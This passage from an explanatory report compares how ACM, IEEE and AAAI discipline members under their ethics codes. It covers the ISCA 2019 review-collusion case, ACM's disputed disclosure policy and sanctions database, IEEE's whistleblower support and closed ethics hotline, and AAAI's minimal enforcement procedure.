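A ban matters much less to an offender who doesn't need to publish. A company researcher can keep working on a project during a ban while colleagues submit the paper. Mandryk's guidance allows authors to thank a banned contributor in the acknowledgements, which seems to conflict with ACM's rule that a paper must list as an author everyone who meets the authorship criteria.

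A letter to the employer is the ACM penalty most likely to affect someone in industry, and under its published penalties ACM commits to sending one only at Level V. A university will probably treat plagiarism as misconduct in a central part of an academic's job, whereas a product team's manager may see it as someone else's concern. ACM also tells only the complainant and the accused about most decisions, so a future employer may not find out.

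ACM has begun to work on penalties that would apply beyond its own publications. Delman told Retraction Watch that ACM's new CLEAR task force, which will include the Computing Research Association, aims to agree on common policies, share information and develop penalties for offenders. The task force is at an early stage, but shared bans would stop a banned academic from submitting to another publisher's conference.

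## The ISCA 2019 case and the dispute over naming offenders

The one expulsion that ACM has described in detail began with a conference paper. ACM and IEEE jointly sponsor the International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA), a prestigious conference on the design of processors and other hardware. Its 2019 program committee accepted a paper by Huixiang Chen, a doctoral student at the University of Florida who died in June 2019.

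That month, members of the field asked ACM and IEEE to investigate rumours about the conference. ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021) lists the allegations as academic bullying, breaches of reviewers' confidentiality and improper influence on the reviews. ISCA used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers are not supposed to know one another's identities. An author who learned the reviewers' names could lobby them.

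### Why the first inquiry found nothing

Falsafi and Torrellas announced in *SIGARCH/TCCA statement on investigating reviewing irregularities* that an investigation was under way. They chaired ACM's special interest group on computer architecture (SIGARCH) and its IEEE counterpart, the Technical Committee on Computer Architecture. SIGARCH soon added that people had made allegations about other conferences, including private requests to support a paper under review. It said ACM was investigating these confidentially.

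ACM's staff and two of its committees looked into the ISCA rumours and could not substantiate them. Meanwhile, SIGARCH and the IEEE committee set up a joint inquiry into the conference's reviewing. According to SIGARCH's *Information about the ISCA19 investigation*, two of the inquiry's four members were leading members of the ISCA program committee and two were senior researchers from outside it. None of the four had reviewed the paper, and at least one lawyer advised them. The societies' publication policies required them to keep the members' names secret, so other researchers could not check the members for conflicts of interest.

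The inquiry closed in December 2019. SIGARCH's *Outcome of investigation on ISCA 2019 paper* reported no evidence of misconduct in the review process. The precautions against bias were reasonable, but the inquiry had little evidence. The allegations had come in anonymous emails, so the investigators had no complainant to question. They interviewed reviewers and program committee members, but anyone who had broken the rules had a reason to keep quiet.

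### The second investigation

In January 2020 an anonymous blogger posted confidential material from the conference, including submission details, reviewers' comments and authors' names. ACM considered the leak the first verifiable proof that somebody had breached the secrecy of the reviews, and the case reopened as a result. ACM also learned of a witness whom the first inquiry had not interviewed.

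ACM and IEEE announced a new Joint Investigative Committee on 14 February 2020. Its members came from ACM's ethics committee, ACM's Publications Board and the Board's Ethics and Plagiarism Committee, with a representative from IEEE. ACM screened the members for conflicts of interest, hired a law firm, professional investigators and forensics experts, and opened anonymous telephone and email tip lines.

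The investigators contacted about 75 members of the program committee and interviewed roughly 20 people in depth. They translated and summarised hundreds of messages and social media posts, questioned the supplier of ISCA's submission software and examined several devices. The work took more than 800 hours between March and September 2020. Much of it relied on access to people and records that ACM had as an organiser of the conference and would lack in a case about a company's product.

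On 29 October 2020 the Publications Board unanimously accepted three main findings. First, several people had intentionally and repeatedly shared the names and scores of ISCA reviewers, and had colluded to support a submission by asking others to draft messages for the conference's review system. Collusion is an agreement among authors and reviewers to raise or lower papers' scores for reasons other than merit. Second, investigators had found breaches of reviewer confidentiality at two other conferences, HPCA in 2019 and ASPLOS in 2017. Third, an ISCA author had coerced a co-author, who had repeatedly questioned whether the results were correct, into going ahead with a submission.

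The committee required "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" test in ACM's procedure for Code hearings. It saw signs of further wrongdoing and suspected that some people had not been candid, but could not tie that evidence to individuals firmly enough. ACM may therefore have punished fewer people than took part.

Penalties ranged from warning letters and a retraction to bans at the two highest levels of ACM's scale. The longest ban, which covered publishing, reviewing and editing, was for 15 years. Some people appealed to ACM's President, Gabriele Kotsis, who upheld the decisions. ACM published the results on 8 February 2021, 20 months after the first requests to investigate. Its average publishing case takes less than half that time.

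### The one name ACM published

The February announcement named nobody. ACM had passed the report to its ethics committee and to IEEE, which was still deciding what to do. The Joint Investigative Committee then filed a complaint under the Code against Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida and Chen's supervisor. On 11 June 2021, two years after the first complaints, the Council voted unanimously to revoke Li's membership.

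According to the ethics committee's account in Communications of the ACM, Li repeatedly told Chen who was reviewing Chen's ISCA paper and the scores they gave. At Li's request, Chen drafted messages of support, which Li passed to reviewers, who posted Chen's text in two instances. The committee also reported that Li coerced Chen into publishing after Chen warned that the work contained incorrect or falsified results, and that Li had shared a reviewer login for ASPLOS 2017 with students so they could download confidential drafts. It said Li knowingly put forward false theories and spurious procedural arguments to obstruct the investigation.

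ACM barred Li from all its activities and from publishing with it until 2036, which fits the 15-year ban it had announced in February without naming the offender. Neither that announcement nor the ethics committee's account mentions Chen's death.

ACM withheld Li's name until June, but in March Retraction Watch (2021) named Li as the student's supervisor and reported that the university had placed Li on paid leave after ACM's announcement. ACM had given the conference, the year and the type of misconduct, which was enough for people who knew the field to identify Li.

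ACM did not name the others it had punished. A committee reviewing its disclosure rules later described a case in which ACM expelled a member for gross scientific misconduct and also uncovered a peer review collusion ring, but publicly identified only one person in the ring. Communications of the ACM (2023) says this case started the committee's work. It does not name the conference or the person, but the details match ISCA 2019, and the Council formed the committee in the same month that it expelled Li. SIGARCH's *Report from the ACM Disclosure Committee* also credits much of the proposed change to activism by SIGARCH and the CARES committees, volunteer groups that help people take complaints to the right part of ACM.

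### What the draft policy would have changed

Marty Wolf, who also chaired the ethics committee, led the five-person disclosure committee. In March 2023 it published Draft 2 of a policy and asked ACM members to comment by 9 April.

Draft 2 distinguished minor from more serious violations. A minor violation caused harm that could be repaired, and the offender generally accepted responsibility and was willing to improve. ACM would generally tell only the parties and whoever oversaw the penalty. The larger changes, compared below with ACM's existing practice, applied to serious violations.

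| Who might learn of a serious violation | ACM's practice in early 2023 | Draft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complainant | The finding and the penalty | The same, with exceptions for safety or at the complainant's request |
| Witnesses | Generally nothing | The nature of the violation and the penalty |
| Leaders of the affected community | Whether a person may take a particular role, if they check | Name, finding and penalty, if some members already knew of the harm |
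| Employer | Notice in some cases, as part of the penalty | ACM may give the name, finding and penalty |
| Other organisations | No general arrangement | Name, if sharing it would reduce harm and they agree to confidentiality |
| The public | Usually nothing about the person | Total numbers of complaints and findings, and each case's offence, venue and approximate date, without the name |

The draft thus did not call for naming offenders publicly. In the ISCA case, ACM would have identified the other members of the ring to SIGARCH's leaders, conference leaders and the CARES committee, but not to every researcher who submitted papers to them. The draft did allow ACM to make wider disclosure part of a penalty.

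The totals would have covered every type of complaint, showing how many ACM dismissed, how many ended in minor or serious findings and how many remained open. Outsiders could then have counted findings under the Code, which they cannot do from the ranges in the committee's article.

### The arguments over telling the community

The committee argued for disclosure mainly because excluding an offender from a role does not repair the damage to a community. Without disclosure, a researcher who has lost confidence in a conference's reviewing, or who feels threatened at its events, cannot tell whether ACM has acted, so people make assumptions. The committee reasoned that if ACM reported its findings, members would trust the process more and report more misconduct, and potential offenders would expect consequences.

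The ISCA case supports the first part of this argument. For months, researchers had rumours, an anonymous blog and an official statement that nothing was wrong. Even after the penalties, authors could not know whether a member of the ring would review their next submission once a ban ended. The committee offered no data for its prediction that misconduct would fall. The prediction about reporting is more plausible, since APS also attributed part of its rise in complaints to greater trust.

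The committee weighed disclosure against the harm to people whom ACM hopes will return to good standing. Others may bring up an old offence long after the offender has changed. Even under the existing rules, information from confidential notices had spread, suspicion of an investigation had damaged careers, and some communities had gone beyond ACM's penalties by shunning offenders. A community leader who learns a name might pass it on, and ACM could not undo that.

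The legal objection may have carried more weight. A US law firm specialising in ethics and compliance told ACM that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant" under Draft 2. It warned that leaving out a name would not remove this risk if readers familiar with a case could identify the person, and that people might also challenge ACM's procedures in court. The firm thought ACM had no duty to identify even known harassers, and ACM's existing rules already allowed disclosure in cases of serious harm.

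That last point is true of Li, whom ACM named under the old rules because the Council told the ethics committee to issue a statement. It does not help much with the rest of the ring. Disclosure by exception depends on the Council choosing to act, while Draft 2 would have made it normal to tell community leaders. Truth is a defence to defamation in American courts, so ACM could expect to win a case over a well-supported finding. It would still have to pay for the defence, and might have to produce confidential witness evidence. In the second half of 2022 alone, ACM spent more than $125,000 on legal and investigative fees.

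Some members who commented on the draft disclosure policy wanted ACM to disclose more, and others wanted it to disclose less. In a thread on ACM's *About the Disclosure Policy category*, a member of the Ethics and Plagiarism Committee, writing in a personal capacity, supported the draft but found it too cautious. This member wanted ACM to publish anonymous summaries of every disciplinary action, so that volunteers could learn where the limits were, and to publicly name those who committed grave offences. Elsewhere on the forum, a commenter wanted to delete a clause that let ACM depart from the policy in particular cases, because unplanned disclosures could add to the defamation risk. Another doubted that every witness needed to know the outcome.

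### What became of the draft

The committee planned to take unresolved questions to the Council in June 2023, but ACM still had no final policy that November. ACM's *SIG Governing Board Meeting* (2023), the minutes of a November meeting of special interest group leaders, records a question about three young researchers who had filed an ethics complaint against an ACM Fellow. The ethics committee dealt with the complaint but barred the three from sharing the outcome. ACM's President, Yannis Ioannidis, replied that ACM could not reveal names, for ethical and legal reasons, and was working on a policy to provide anonymised examples and statistics.

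As the minutes summarise it, this plan was narrower than Draft 2, since Ioannidis did not mention telling community leaders or employers. ACM's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* for the year to June 2024 lists consultation on the disclosure policy as running from August 2021 to March 2024, but does not give a result. Later in 2024 the menu on ACM's website included a "Policy on Complaint Process Disclosure", almost the same title as the draft's, so ACM had probably adopted some version of the policy. There appears to be no public account of the Council's vote, and it is unclear which of the draft's provisions remained.

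ACM's later publications resemble what Ioannidis described. ACM publishes totals and anonymised cases for publishing offences, including a 25-year ban on an unnamed organiser over citations, but the cases omit the venue and date that Draft 2 would have required for serious violations. ACM does not appear to publish a similar table for complaints under the Code or its harassment policy, so readers cannot tell whether it has upheld any Code complaint since expelling Li.

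### The confidential database

ACM relies on a private database to enforce penalties it does not publish. SIGCHI calls it the Violations Database, while ACM calls it the Sanctions Database. ACM's chief executive, Vicki Hanson, started it after ACM revised its harassment policies, according to ACM's *SIG Governing Board Meeting* (2024). Before that, conference organisers could not reliably check whether a volunteer was banned.

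Only ACM's chief executive, its chief operating officer and certain volunteer leaders may query it. The volunteers include conference and program chairs, journal editors-in-chief, and the heads of special interest groups, boards and councils. They can check prospective committee members, editors, attendees, authors and award nominees, and can upload a spreadsheet of names instead of entering them one at a time.

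If no active sanction matches, the chair hears nothing and can go ahead. If there is a match, according to SIGCHI, the chair is told to expect a reply within 48 hours. The ACM Advocate, who also handles harassment complaints, first confirms that the search found the right person. The chair then learns whether a sanction applies to the role, but not what the person did or how long the ban lasts. SIGCHI therefore tells its chairs to check again for each new position rather than assume that someone is still banned.

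This secrecy protects offenders' privacy and lets them return once a ban ends. However, it prevents a chair from judging risks that the ban does not cover. A chair who learns that somebody may not serve on a program committee cannot tell whether the person leaked reviewers' names or harassed a student, and so cannot warn anyone. Once the ban expires, a check returns nothing, so a former member of the ISCA ring could join another program committee without its chair learning of the offence.

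In the database's first year or so, chairs and ACM's systems queried it close to 400,000 times, and no query returned anyone barred from the role. Communications of the ACM took this as good evidence that offenders comply voluntarily. The lack of matches could also arise because SIGCHI asks its chairs to let volunteers decline a position before anyone checks them, so an offender can withdraw without producing a match. Matches should also be rare because ACM punishes few people. According to the forum discussion, a few conferences might not yet have a checking process, and in late 2023 Ioannidis said that some leaders might not know they should consult ACM. By April 2024 Hanson described breaches of bans as rare, which suggests that there had been some.

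ACM can check authors automatically when they submit papers, but SIGCHI found reviewers much harder to monitor. That is a serious gap for cases like ISCA, where the misconduct involved the reviewing. The database is also ACM's alone. Ioannidis raised the possibility of working with IEEE and perhaps AAAI, but IEEE keeps a separate database, and SIGCHI's guidance for jointly sponsored events leaves the registration check to the lead organisation.

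## IEEE: member discipline, public notices and ethics support

IEEE co-sponsors ISCA with ACM and joined the investigation there. It disciplines its members under its Bylaw I-110, which also allows it to help engineers who get into trouble for obeying its Code of Ethics. Everyone who joins IEEE agrees to abide by the Code, according to IEEE's *Ethical Guidelines & Policies*.

### Grounds, hearing and vote

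The rules described here are from the bylaws IEEE posted in March 2022, which it may have amended since. Anyone may file a complaint against a member, or against a nonmember taking part in an IEEE activity. IEEE can discipline a member for materially violating the Code or IEEE's other rules, or for other conduct "seriously prejudicial to IEEE", a ground that protects the organisation more than the public.

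The Ethics and Member Conduct Committee handles complaints under the bylaw, but IEEE may send many of them to other parts of the organization. Disputes about conferences, standards, money or publishing can go to the part of IEEE that oversees that area. IEEE's publishing staff and volunteers are therefore more likely than the ethics committee to handle a plagiarism complaint.

If the committee starts proceedings against a member, IEEE's President appoints a hearing board with the agreement of the Board of Directors. The hearing board may consider only evidence presented at the hearing, where the accused or a representative can testify and challenge the case. It needs a two-thirds vote of the members present to find against the accused. It then either recommends a penalty or leaves the choice to the directors.

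The directors review the finding and the penalty, and need a two-thirds vote of those present to uphold each. They may reduce a recommended penalty but not increase it. A director who signed the complaint cannot vote. The main differences from ACM's 2022 procedure are the time limit and the size of the majority.

| | ACM | IEEE |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for complaints | 180 days from the violation, unless the chair accepts a late one | Five years from the act, or from when the complainant could reasonably have discovered it |
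| Who hears a contested case | The Council, or three of its members | A hearing board, then the Board of Directors |
| Majority needed | Three-fourths of the whole Council, or two of the three | Two-thirds of those present, at both stages |
| Final ballot | Secret in the Council | Recorded |

A director's absence does not count against a finding at IEEE, whereas a Council member's absence does at ACM. IEEE's time limit also suits complaints about faulty products much better than ACM's does.

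The directors can impose four sanctions. Censure is a letter of reprimand. Revocation, which IEEE added after 2010, moves a Senior Member or Fellow to another grade, so the directors can remove an honour that matters to academics without expelling anyone. Suspension removes the rights of membership, including service on IEEE committees, for a set period. Expulsion ends membership, though an expelled member can return if two-thirds of the directors present agree.

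The committee can end a membership by itself only if it concludes that the person lied in an application for membership or for a higher grade. It then terminates the membership and reports this to the directors. The person may offer an explanation, but the case does not go to a hearing board.

IEEE's directors must tell the accused what they decided. They may also tell the members about an expulsion, suspension or censure and describe the circumstances, but they are not required to. That list of sanctions does not include revocation of a grade.

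### Penalties without a hearing

IEEE defines a second set of penalties, called "other disciplinary actions," in its Policy 7.10. They include removal from office and a temporary or permanent ban from leadership positions. A lawsuit shows how IEEE uses them.

In 2024 IEEE removed Min Wu as president of its Signal Processing Society after other members complained. Wu sued to be reinstated, and a New York appeals court unanimously ruled for IEEE on 30 December 2025. According to the ruling, published on FindLaw as *In re Min Wu v. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers*, IEEE interviewed Wu and others, asked for written answers and allowed an appeal against the first finding. The directors then shortened Wu's ban on holding leadership positions, which runs through December 2027.

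Wu argued that IEEE should have used its separate procedure for removing officers and should have held a hearing. The court rejected both arguments because members accept the bylaws when they join, and removal from office is not one of the four sanctions that require a hearing. The judges asked only whether IEEE had followed its own rules and acted rationally, so they did not decide whether its reading of Wu's statements was the best one. They noted that other readings were possible but held that it was "not irrational" to conclude that the statements had harmed another member's reputation.

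The decision should reassure societies that fear lawsuits over discipline, at least in New York and on matters of procedure. Defamation, which ACM's lawyers worried about most, is a separate claim. The ruling also shows that IEEE can impose a ban of more than three years without a hearing board. The bylaw does not provide for notifying members of such bans, and there may be no public record of a ban if the person accepts it quietly.

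### The reporting line

IEEE reorganised its complaints system in 2021. It opened a single reporting line for all kinds of misconduct, and an outside company takes the reports by telephone or online. People can report anonymously, though IEEE warned in its *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021) that this makes an investigation harder. IEEE also raised the time limit for complaints from two years to five and set up a separate Conduct Review Committee to examine allegations, according to its member publication, *The Institute* (June 2021). That committee made the first finding in Wu's case.

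These changes made it easier to complain, but IEEE has since narrowed the reports it accepts. In its 2021 guidance, IEEE invited reports about bribery, discrimination, environmental, health and safety matters, and any other potential violation of the law. In a later version, it lists mostly matters within its own operations, such as conference finances, standards working groups and plagiarism. It still accepts reports of an "egregious ethical violation", but only if they concern IEEE's business and activities. It does not accept reports about other organisations, including members' employers.

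IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* sets further limits. Membership alone does not give IEEE jurisdiction. A report must name individuals, identify the IEEE rule they broke and show evidence of a breach or of harm to IEEE's operations. IEEE does not review "potential, hypothetical, or future issues", and it may stop a review if someone begins related legal proceedings.

Suppose an IEEE member at a car company approves braking software they know is unsafe. This could be a material violation of the Code under the bylaw, because the Code commits engineers to protecting public safety. But IEEE would probably decline a complaint under its reporting rules because the complaint concerns an employer, and it could also call the danger hypothetical if nobody had crashed yet. The complainant's best hope would be the rule that lets IEEE review actions that materially affect its own reputation,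 which is more likely to help in cases that have already become scandals.

IEEE's published rules leave less room for such a case than ACM's, which let ACM decline it but don't require it to. In practice, IEEE disciplines people mainly for what they do inside IEEE, even though its Code covers all their professional work.

IEEE also does little to encourage complaints. According to IEEE's *Committee Vision and Mission*, the ethics committee may not "solicit or otherwise invite complaints" or advise individuals about them, though it may explain how to report misconduct. IEEE Computer Society's *CS Assist* describes a group of volunteers who help people at the society's conferences report misconduct. If APS is right that visibility brings in complaints, IEEE probably receives fewer because of its approach.

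### What the public notices reveal

IEEE sometimes announces a sanction to its members in its magazine, IEEE Spectrum. *Notice to Membership*, from November 2023, reported that the directors had suspended a Senior Member for five years. A hearing board had found a violation of Section II, Subsection 8 of the Code, which, as revised in 2020, forbids harassment, including sexual harassment and bullying. The directors upheld the finding and decided to tell the membership. The notice gives the member's name, grade and the states where the member had worked at universities, but does not describe the conduct.

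IEEE's other notices since 2020 include a three-year suspension and several expulsions. The suspension cited article 9 of the Code as worded before the 2020 revision, which required members to avoid injuring others, their property, reputation or employment "by false or malicious action". Most of the notices do not describe what the person did.

These notices are clear evidence that IEEE enforces its Code, because they name a person, a finding and a penalty. IEEE is more open about this than ACM, which has publicly named only one expelled member in recent years. But the notices are poor evidence of what conduct IEEE punishes, because a section number identifies only a type of offence. An article about injuring others, for example, could cover a malicious rumour or a false accusation. Neither of the two articles cited here is the one on public safety.

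A five-year suspension may also be less severe than it sounds. Nonmembers can publish with IEEE, so a suspended researcher could still submit papers unless IEEE had also banned them from publishing. For an engineer in industry, the public notice may matter more than the suspension, because an employer can find it by searching for the person's name.

IEEE does not appear to publish annual totals of complaints, dismissals and findings under Bylaw I-110 for any year through 2026. Unlike ACM, it also refuses to tell complainants how their cases ended. Someone who reports an IEEE member may therefore learn the result only if the directors choose to announce it publicly.

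### BART and Virginia Edgerton

The American Institute of Electrical Engineers, which later merged with another institute to form IEEE, adopted a code in 1912 that made protecting the interests of clients or employers an engineer's first duty. By the 1970s, IEEE members were asking what an engineer should do when an employer's interests conflicted with public safety. Joseph Herkert's encyclopedia entry, *Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers*, describes this change.

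A case at San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) forced IEEE to consider the question. Around 1972, three IEEE members working on the railway found safety problems in the design of its automatic train control. Their managers repeatedly brushed them aside, so they went to BART's board of directors. The board rejected their concerns, and BART fired them soon afterwards. Later investigations confirmed their concerns, according to a 1999 account by Unger, a computer scientist who led IEEE's inquiry into the case.

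The engineers sued. In March 1974, IEEE's Committee on Social Implications of Technology voted 16 to 0 for a resolution calling on IEEE to intervene on their behalf and set up a permanent support system. The committee suggested mediation, investigations with published findings, lawsuits and public condemnation of unfair employers.

In early 1975, IEEE filed a brief as an *amicus curiae*, an outsider who offers a court legal arguments. IEEE argued that an engineer's employment contract contains an implied term that the engineer will protect the public, so an employer breaks the contract by dismissing an engineer wholly or substantially for doing so. This argument would have let engineers use a professional code in court. IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute* (2017), an article by former members of IEEE's ethics bodies, reproduces it.

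No court ruled on it, because the parties settled. Unger reports that people credit the brief with bringing about the settlement. That is plausible, but there is no judgment to show how much the brief mattered. The settlement also set no precedent for other engineers.

IEEE then had to decide how to enforce the Code it had adopted in 1974. Some directors wanted procedures only for disciplining members. The board that represented IEEE's members in the United States also wanted support for engineers whose jobs were at risk because they had followed the Code. The two sides agreed to both, and in 1978 IEEE founded the Member Conduct Committee to run them.

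The new committee's first support case involved Virginia Edgerton, an engineer who worked on computing for New York City's emergency services. Edgerton had warned that a new police dispatch system was degrading the 911 emergency system, and lost the job as a result. In 1977 Edgerton telephoned Walter Elden, an engineer active in IEEE's ethics work, to ask for help, and Elden passed the request to Unger, according to *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers* on the engineering history site ETHW. The committee recommended support, and the directors approved it in 1978 or 1979, depending on the account. The committee did not publicise the case, but the Committee on Social Implications of Technology did.

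In the 18 years after the Edgerton case, IEEE hardly used its support procedure and, by Unger's count, used its disciplinary procedure only once, although it had a working disciplinary committee. Unger attributed the lack of support cases to poor publicity, since most members didn't know that the Code existed or that IEEE could help them. This would also have kept disciplinary complaints low.

### The ethics hotline

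In 1995 the directors set up a new Ethics Committee, which Unger later chaired. It sent the Code to members every year, started a regular ethics column and, in August 1996, opened a hotline for engineers with ethical problems at work. IEEE staff answered routine questions and passed the rest to volunteers on the committee, usually by email. The volunteers gave no legal advice, did not tell callers what to do and did not speak for IEEE.

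The hotline received one or two enquiries a week. Some concerned the kind of publishing disputes that make up most of ACM's caseload, such as reviewers misusing papers. Others were about dangerous or illegal work. One engineer had found that a misplaced relief valve in their company's infant respirator could cause dangerously high pressure in a baby's lungs. A hospital software engineer reported a plan to cut back on testing to make up time on a late project for monitoring intensive care patients. A third engineer had been ordered to falsify chip tests to cheat a supplier.

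These were the callers' accounts. Unger (1999), in *IEEE Engineering Ethics Cases*, acknowledged that the committee had not carefully investigated most of the cases and did not know how most had ended. Volunteers sometimes told callers that they had probably been treated badly but could not prove it and should look for another job. Still, the hotline brought IEEE complaints from people inside the companies concerned, which computing societies rarely receive.

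Hotline volunteers also referred callers to the Member Conduct Committee. Two of the cases Unger lists led to support from IEEE, the first since the Edgerton case. One hotline caller, Salvador Castro, was fired by an employer that had refused to fix a defect in its infant incubators. IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, by Elden, says that a medical engineer from the hotline met Castro and judged that the request had merit. The directors then voted to support Castro and to enter the case when it reached court. Castro may be the engineer in Unger's account of the respirator, although the two descriptions of the device differ.

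IEEE helped engineers only after their employers had dismissed them, as a volunteer pointed out about the BART, Edgerton and Castro cases in ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics*. A hotline could in principle reach engineers earlier, while they are still deciding what to do.

### Why IEEE closed it

IEEE's Executive Committee ordered the hotline to close in August 1997, a year after it opened. The Insurance Committee had recommended this because it thought the hotline too risky, and IEEE's lawyers feared lawsuits. The Ethics Committee had no chance to argue its case before the decision.

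A task force then reviewed the matter and reported in February 1998 that insurers would cover the hotline for about $5,000 a year per million dollars of liability. It recommended reopening the hotline immediately, but the Executive Committee refused. The treasurer called the available insurance unsatisfactory without explaining why, and repeated the lawyers' warning. Another officer questioned whether the Ethics Committee's bylaw allowed it to run a hotline at all, although the same board had approved both the bylaw and the hotline. The Executive Committee heard from IEEE's lawyer in a closed session that Unger could not attend.

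A plan for a fund to help engineers in disputes with their employers also failed. IEEE is a tax-exempt charity, and its lawyer worried that the tax authority might treat payments from the fund as an illegal private benefit. The lawyer advised asking the authority for a ruling, which would cost $5,000 to $10,000. IEEE decided not to ask, for fear that a request would draw attention to its other activities.

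Wally Read, IEEE's President in 1996, raised a different objection. In 1998 he held that IEEE "should not be involved in employer-employee ethical disputes". His objection concerned the proper role of a society, so insurance could not resolve it. IEEE's members include both managers and the engineers they manage. Like ACM, IEEE cannot obtain a company's records, so a public finding against an employer could easily be wrong.

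Former committee members wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that IEEE never published its reasons. Most of what outsiders know about those reasons comes from Unger, whose programme IEEE had closed and who was not present when the lawyer gave the advice. The lawyer may have had better arguments than the ones Unger heard.

Unger's evidence on lawsuits is nevertheless strong. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants answered over 7,000 ethics calls a year, and none had led to a lawsuit. The American Association of University Professors had advised academics about job disputes for decades without a lawsuit, and had run a support fund for more than 40 years without losing its tax status. The professors' association is the better comparison because its advice often concerned disputes with employers. IEEE also accepted larger risks in its work on technical standards. Insurers considered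 that work so risky that IEEE carried the liability itself, and a lawsuit over a standard had cost the American Society of Mechanical Engineers $4.74 million. The fear of lawsuits was reasonable, but it does not explain why IEEE closed the hotline and kept the standards work. Its leaders evidently did not consider helping dissenting engineers central to IEEE's work, as standards are.

### What the committee may do now

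IEEE restricted its ethics bodies further. In 1998 it shortened their members' terms and barred the Ethics Committee from advising individuals. It merged the Ethics Committee with the Member Conduct Committee in 2001. The combined committee gradually stopped hearing employment disputes, and in 2005 a sentence in its operations manual made this formal.

Elden began challenging these limits in 2015. Elden argued that a rule in an operations manual could not overrule the Code, which commits members to supporting colleagues in following it, or the bylaws, which provide for support. Karen Bartleson, IEEE's President in 2017, referred the question to a committee on ethics programmes. In *Recommendations to the IEEE Ad Hoc Committee on Ethics Programs*, Elden, Larsen and colleagues (2017) asked the committee to restore advice and support and to train members in the Code.

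Bylaw I-110 still allowed IEEE to support engineers in 2022. An engineer whose livelihood is at risk for following the Code may ask the Ethics and Member Conduct Committee for help, even if the request accuses an employer. The committee investigates and reports to the directors, who may publish findings in the engineer's favour or file another brief like the one in the BART case. The bylaw does not require them to act. IEEE will not help a member who is the subject of a misconduct complaint.

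The reporting line does not provide a way to request support. IEEE tells members who have problems with their employers to consult those employers or find their own lawyers. An engineer who had read the bylaw could still write to the committee, but there appears to be no public case of IEEE supporting anyone since the hotline closed.

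## AAAI and IJCAI

AAAI and IJCAI focus on artificial intelligence, while ACM and IEEE cover all of computing. AAAI is a membership society like ACM, with elected officers, a magazine and a large annual conference. IJCAI, which runs the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, dates from 1969 and appears to have no individual members to discipline.

### A code adapted from ACM's

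AAAI's governing body, the Executive Council, adopted a Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct on 28 January 2019. AAAI based it on the code ACM had adopted seven months earlier, and credits ACM's drafters by name. The AAAI code keeps ACM's four sections and almost all of the wording, and most of the changes replace "computing professional" with "AI professional". A phrase added to the preamble makes the Code a standard of conduct for AAAI members in particular.

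AAAI added no principle about AI to the code it copied from ACM. The passages that seem most relevant to AI, on machine learning and unpredictable systems, are ACM's. Copying the code saved AAAI years of drafting, and people who belong to both societies don't face conflicting duties. But ACM wrote for everyone in computing, so AAAI's members get no guidance on questions particular to their field, such as when to release a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it.

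The main change is in principle 4.2, on enforcement. ACM's version refers to a separate enforcement policy. Under AAAI's version, a report of a violation "may be reviewed" by the Executive Council or a committee it appoints. A member who has broken the Code may then face disciplinary measures, including suspension or expulsion under Article VI, Section 6 of the bylaws. Because of the word "may", the Council can ignore a report without giving a reason. ACM can also decline complaints, but the chair of its ethics committee must tell both sides in writing.

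### A one-sentence procedure

Article VI, Section 6 allows the Council to suspend or expel a member "for cause" if two-thirds of all Council members agree. AAAI must first send the member written notice with reasons and hold a hearing. ACM's procedure covers much more than this section, which is a single sentence of 68 words.

| | ACM | AAAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for complaints | 180 days from the violation, unless the chair accepts a late one | None |
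| Investigation | Preliminary inquiry, which ACM aims to finish in six months | No provision |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | None beyond "for cause" |
| Votes needed to expel after a hearing | Three-fourths of the whole Council, or two of a three-member panel | Two-thirds of the whole Executive Council |
| Appeal | To the Appeals Committee | None |
| Confidentiality and retaliation | Rules on both | No provision |

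AAAI's Council has 16 voting members, four officers and 12 elected councillors, so an expulsion needs at least 11 votes. Some committee chairs also sit on the Council without a vote, and the threshold would be higher if they count as members. According to AAAI's list of officers, three of the 16 voters work at IBM Research. Unlike ACM's procedure, neither the Code nor Section 6 requires councillors to stand aside when the accused is a colleague.

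A society that rarely disciplines anyone may not need a long procedure, since the Council can work out the details of a hearing when a case arises. The phrase "as required by law" in Section 6 also brings in whatever protections California, where AAAI is incorporated, gives members of nonprofit organisations. But people considering a complaint can't know who will investigate, what evidence they need or whether AAAI will keep their names private. AAAI could also be at a disadvantage in court because it has few written rules to cite. In Min Wu's lawsuit, the judges ruled for IEEE largely because it had followed its own written rules.

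An accused member can avoid the hearing by resigning, or by not paying dues, which ends membership automatically. By a simple majority, the Council can readmit members it has expelled if they ask to return, a lower bar than IEEE sets.

AAAI has an Ethics Chair, but it does not appear to have published a fuller procedure, a count of complaints under the Code, or the name of anyone it has suspended or expelled. There is no public evidence that it has enforced the Code against a member.

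### Events and publications

On the day it adopted the ethics code, AAAI also approved a separate *Code of Conduct for Conferences and Events* (2019), which forbids harassment, intimidation and sustained disruption and applies to everyone who attends, including nonmembers. AAAI's representatives can immediately remove an offender, temporarily or permanently, or call the police. A subcommittee of the Council then reviews the complaint, and the Council can end an offender's membership under Section 6.

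AAAI commits to reviewing reports under its event rules, but not reports under its ethics code. It therefore promises to look into a complaint that someone bullied a student at a poster session, but not a complaint that a member knowingly released a dangerous system. AAAI can more easily find witnesses to the bullying, which partly justifies the difference. The event rules also bind sponsors, so they are among the few AAAI rules that apply to companies. They cover a sponsor's conduct at the event but not its products.

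AAAI shortened its publishing rules in 2024. In June, it promised in its *Publication Ethics and Malpractice Statement* (2024) to investigate every plagiarism allegation thoroughly. The possible penalties were retraction, notice to the authors' employers and exclusion from AAAI meetings. A month later, AAAI issued a new version without the paragraph containing that promise and those penalties. It kept the commitment to remove any work that falls short of the statement's standards, but listed no penalties for people. AAAI does not appear to have explained the change. Its conference rules now include penalties for people, but do not mention writing to employers.

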